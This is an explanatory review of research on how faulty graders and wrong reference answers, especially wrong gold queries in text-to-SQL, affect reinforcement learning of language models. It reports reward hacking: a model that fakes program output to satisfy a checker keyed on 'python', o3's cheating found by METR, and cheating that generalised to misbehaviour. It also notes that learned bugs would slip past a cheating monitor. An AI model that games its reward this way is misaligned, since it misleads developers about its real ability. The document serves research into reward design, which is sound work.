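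*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) introduced several kinds of repeated error into a checker for arithmetic problems. Consistently rejecting some correct answers mostly delayed learning. When one checker rejected every answer written in English, a Qwen model began answering in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved.

Consistently accepting wrong answers did more damage. One checker had a loose relative tolerance, so it accepted answers that were merely close to the right one. By about step 50, it accepted nearly everything the model wrote. In most groups, every answer then got the same reward, and the model stopped improving before it could do the arithmetic exactly. A stricter version accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced a worse final model, apparently because the model learned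 to aim for that side. A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to the harm it will do.

The worst result came from a checker that accepted any output containing the word "python". The model learned to write a short program and then make up what the program printed, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the checker looked for "Certainly" instead, the model mostly kept reasoning soundly and just added the word, and its accuracy stopped rising but did not collapse.

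Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the pattern of a grader's errors matters more than their number. The most dangerous errors are false acceptances that a model can trigger on any problem, such as the one for "python". Errors tied to particular problems tend to lower accuracy gradually or do limited harm. Most wrong references cause errors of this second kind, since a model cannot make a reference wrong. But if many references have the same kind of bug, the model can learn a habit that it carries over to other problems.

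### Wrong gold queries in text-to-SQL

The best evidence about wrong references in training comes from text-to-SQL, where a model translates questions into database queries and the reference is called the gold query. If the gold query is wrong, a correct query usually fails the check.

Zhu and Choi had experts check and correct a random sample of about 2,500 items from the BIRD training set, and released the result as BIRD-Platinum. Each item has a question, a gold query and some background knowledge, such as what a code in the database means. A language model first looked for errors, running queries on the database. An expert then examined the item before reading the model's report, to avoid relying on it, and drafted a correction. A second expert checked the item and the draft independently. These second reviewers rejected 16.2% of the first corrections, and some items needed four rounds.

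The experts corrected 52.1% of the gold queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the background entries. At least one of these was wrong in 61.1% of the items. They dropped another 1.5% because the database could not answer the question. Three kinds of error in the gold queries were typical:

- Ties: a query returned only one of several rows that shared first place.
- Duplicates: asked how many male users had posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes, a query counted tweets, so a man with three such tweets counted three times. (It also set the threshold at 10 likes.)
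- Missing values: asked for the range of basketball players' body mass index, a query included players whose weight the database records as 0 because nobody had entered it.

The model's error reports were right 90.6% of the time, but it found only 24.5% of the errors. If those rates hold for whole items, deleting everything it flagged, with no other review, would lower the share of faulty items only from 61% to about 55%.

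### How common the errors are

Evaluation sets have similar faults. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the 498 items in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow items that have a public gold query. One Spider question asks for the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf. The gold query swaps the coordinates, so it searches northern Ukraine instead.

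The same four researchers did both this audit and BIRD-Platinum, so the two are not independent. Other groups report lower error rates. Experts at the company Arcwise found errors in 32.3% of Mini-Dev. In *MCI-SQL* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues, most of them at Hunan University, corrected 412 of the 1,534 items in BIRD's full development set, or 27%. Some of the gap may come from what each group counts as an error, since Jin and Zhu include questions that have more than one reasonable reading.

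The errors also change which systems look best. Jin and Zhu corrected 100 development items and regraded 16 text-to-SQL systems on them. Some systems moved by as many as nine places, and CHESS rose from seventh to first as its score went from 62% to 81%. A training reward ranks a model's attempts by the same kind of comparison, so the same kinds of error can rank a wrong attempt above a correct one.

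The audit also used a model reviewer, which caught 85.7% of the faulty items that Arcwise had listed. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 24.5% for BIRD-Platinum, because Arcwise's list contains only the errors that one earlier review had found. The experts behind BIRD-Platinum searched each item at least twice, so their list included more errors that the model could miss.

### Training on corrected and uncorrected data

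Zhu and Choi trained one copy of the model Qwen3-235B on BIRD-Platinum and another on the original BIRD training set, using the same reward. They tested both copies on Spider 2.0 and on two corrected editions of Mini-Dev. Arcwise-Plat-SQL corrects only the gold queries, while Arcwise-Plat-Full also corrects the questions and background knowledge.

| Benchmark | Gain from corrected data, in percentage points |
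|---|---|
| Arcwise-Plat-SQL | 16.1 |
| Arcwise-Plat-Full | 11.0 |
| Spider 2.0, SQLite version | 11.8 |
| Spider 2.0, Snowflake version | 14.0 |

The corrected set won although the original has 3.8 times as many items. For another model, Kimi-K2.6, training on the original data was worse than no training. Its accuracy fell by 7.0 points on Arcwise-Plat-SQL and 5.0 on Arcwise-Plat-Full, while BIRD-Platinum raised it by 7.2 and 5.0. (The run on the original data also used a modified reward, which helped when the data was clean.)

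Many of the original gold queries leave out DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that removes duplicates, where the question requires it. A model trained on the uncorrected data used DISTINCT properly in only 5 of 30 problems that needed it. Zhu and Choi conclude that the model learned this error from the gold queries. BIRD's grading may also have contributed, because it compares results as sets and so does not penalise repeated rows.

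The gains in the table reflect more than the correction of wrong gold queries. The experts also rewrote about a quarter of the questions, and clearer questions are easier to learn from. They also labelled some items with a better grading rule. Training on the corrected questions with the original gold queries would separate these effects.

The model may also have learned the correctors' conventions, for example about ties and missing values, and then scored well on benchmarks that follow them. Some of the same researchers helped correct the two Arcwise-Plat editions. But the gains are about as large on Spider 2.0, whose gold queries other people wrote, so shared conventions can't explain all of the improvement.

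A smaller study compared training sets of equal size. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) took 600 BIRD items and corrected the 372 that had errors. They trained each of five models separately on the original and corrected sets, then tested them on Arcwise's corrected version of Mini-Dev. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original set.

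They also tried an algorithm that adjusts rewards for known error rates, but it did not consistently help. Models trained with it on the original data scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data. The algorithm assumes that errors are random. Even given that half of the gold queries are wrong, it cannot identify which ones, so it cannot correct the sign of the advantages on those items.

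### Queries that match by coincidence

Even when the gold query is correct, the grader can reward a wrong query, because it usually compares their results on only one database. Suppose the question asks for the average value of a customer's orders. The gold query adds up each order and averages the totals, while the model's query averages the prices of single items. If the customer has placed two orders, one for a $10 book and one for a $20 book, both queries return $15. If the first order also included a $30 book, the gold query would return $30 and the model's query would return $20.

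Zhu and Choi checked rewarded queries with VeriEQL, a tool that searches for a small database on which two queries return different results. During 300 steps of training Kimi-K2.6, an average of 32.8% of the positive rewards went to queries that VeriEQL showed were not equivalent to the gold query. The share did not fall as the model improved.

This figure is a share of the rewards given, not of all queries. It could be too low, because VeriEQL sometimes times out or doesn't support a SQL feature that a query uses. It could also be too high, because two queries can return different results on an unusual database even though both answer the question reasonably.

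In *Reward Blindness*, Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason for such errors to persist. If an error leaves the result unchanged, queries with and without it earn the same reward on average, so training doesn't systematically remove it. In their simulation of GRPO, errors that never changed the result were still at their initial rate of 20% after 2,000 steps, while errors that usually changed it fell from 30% to 0.4%. The simulation adjusts two error probabilities and involves no language model, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

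Zhu and Choi's remedy is to give a reward of 0.8 instead of 1 to a query that matches the gold result but fails VeriEQL's test. They don't reduce the reward to 0 because they don't fully trust the tool. The effect of this lower reward depends on the other rewards in the group. If four of eight queries get 1 and four get 0.8, their GRPO advantages are +1 and −1, so training strongly discourages the coincidental matches. But if two get 1, two get 0.8 and four get 0, the advantages are +1.21, +0.77 and −0.99, so training still encourages the coincidental matches, though less than the equivalent queries.

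The modified reward also deducts points when the model doesn't write out how its query uses the background knowledge. Together, the two changes raised accuracy by 2.8 and 3.8 points on the two Arcwise-Plat editions. Running both queries on several databases with different contents could also catch coincidental matches, without depending on what VeriEQL supports.

### An experiment with weak tests

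Coincidental matches cause wrong queries to be accepted, but they don't penalize correct ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how much this kind of error harms a model that writes Python. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analysis before collecting the data. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B was trained on the same 250 MBPP tasks in two sets of five runs, each run lasting 400 steps. One set rewarded the model for passing MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing EvalPlus's extra tests, about 105 per task.

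The weak tests raised the average reward during training by 8.37 points. But on 292 tasks that the models had not trained on, the runs with stronger tests were only 0.20 points ahead. The upper confidence limit was 0.75 points, within the margin of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance. Two other small models gave similar results.

Training improved the first model by only 1.6 to 2.9 points in total, so a loss within the 0.75-point margin could still be a large part of the gain. However, the best estimate is that the weak tests did almost no harm to the model's ability.

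Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and found that only 47.57% were wrong. In the others, the fault usually lay with the extra tests, which rejected correct code, used inputs that the task forbids or required one convention among several. Zhang's first audit rules had put the share of wrong programs at 68.84%, but closer reading cleared more of them. Counting every failure on a stricter suite as a wrong program may therefore overstate false acceptances by a factor of two.

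The share of rewards that went to false acceptances did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. An 800-step follow-up found no growth either, though it could have missed a moderate rise for one of its two models. Zhang describes this as selection rather than learning, because the weak tests rewarded errors the model already made but did not teach it to exploit the gaps in the tests.

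The arithmetic within each group helps explain why. Suppose four of eight programs are correct, two are wrong but pass, and two are wrong and fail. The six that pass each get +0.58, so each correct program gains as much as each wrong one that passes. For training to push only towards wrong programs, every program that passes must be wrong, which was true of 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass. A wrong reference causes this whenever the tests trigger its bug and at least one program has the same bug.

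The experiment therefore provides little evidence about wrong references. Its models are also tiny by current standards, and its tasks are short. But its method for finding weak tests takes little compute and worked well. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs per task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted which tasks would reward incorrect programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

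### Studies that find little harm

Some researchers have found that repeated errors also do surprisingly little harm to training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced some correct answers in the training data with the model's own most common wrong answer. These errors resemble those from a reference that shares the model's mistakes, so they should be close to the worst case. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most results were close to those from clean data. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with 70% wrong. Llama models, and Qwen on problems about graphs, did worse with 50% wrong.

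Zhu and Kang dispute the more extreme claims of this kind. Earlier researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of answers that were supposedly all wrong and reported a loss of less than 5 points. Zhu and Kang checked the set and found that at least 16% of the answers were right. After removing those, they found a loss of 9 points on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. The loss was smaller when fewer of the answers were wrong, at about 1.5 points when 10% were.

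The model trained only on wrong answers did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its final answer in the required box. Much of this model's improvement in mathematics apparently comes from learning to present answers properly, which it can do even with a wrong answer key. Robustness measured on such a model may not carry over to tasks where it has more to learn.

The two sets of findings on mathematics are compatible at low error rates, but neither explains why wrong gold queries do so much more harm in SQL. One likely reason is that SQL errors repeat across problems. A model that learns to leave out DISTINCT can match the wrong references for hundreds of questions, whereas learning a wrong number in one arithmetic problem doesn't help it with the next. If so, a developer should worry more about mistakes that many references share than about the total number of wrong references.

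False rejections alone seem to cost less, as the modest gains from ScaleBox's checkers and the repaired tests in CodeContests+ suggest.

A rising reward is no evidence that the references are right. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong answers than with right ones, because the wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes and were easy for it to reproduce.

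### Learning a bug and cheating

A model that learns to reproduce a reference's bug is rewarded for wrong code, as is one that searches the grader's memory for the answer, but the two cases are otherwise mostly different. In the cases of cheating that METR found, o3 acted in ways that, according to its own output, the user did not intend. A model that learns to leave out DISTINCT writes an ordinary query, and nothing in its prompt indicates that the gold query is wrong.

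The difference may affect how the model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Zhang suggests that natural false acceptances do not involve the cheating behind that result, but did not test this. The distinction could be less clear for a capable model that recognises a reference's mistake and reproduces it for the reward.

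Learned bugs are in one respect harder to catch than deliberate exploits. Zhang searched the wrongly rewarded programs for signs of such exploits and found only genuine attempts with mistakes in them, so a monitor that looks for cheating would pass them all.
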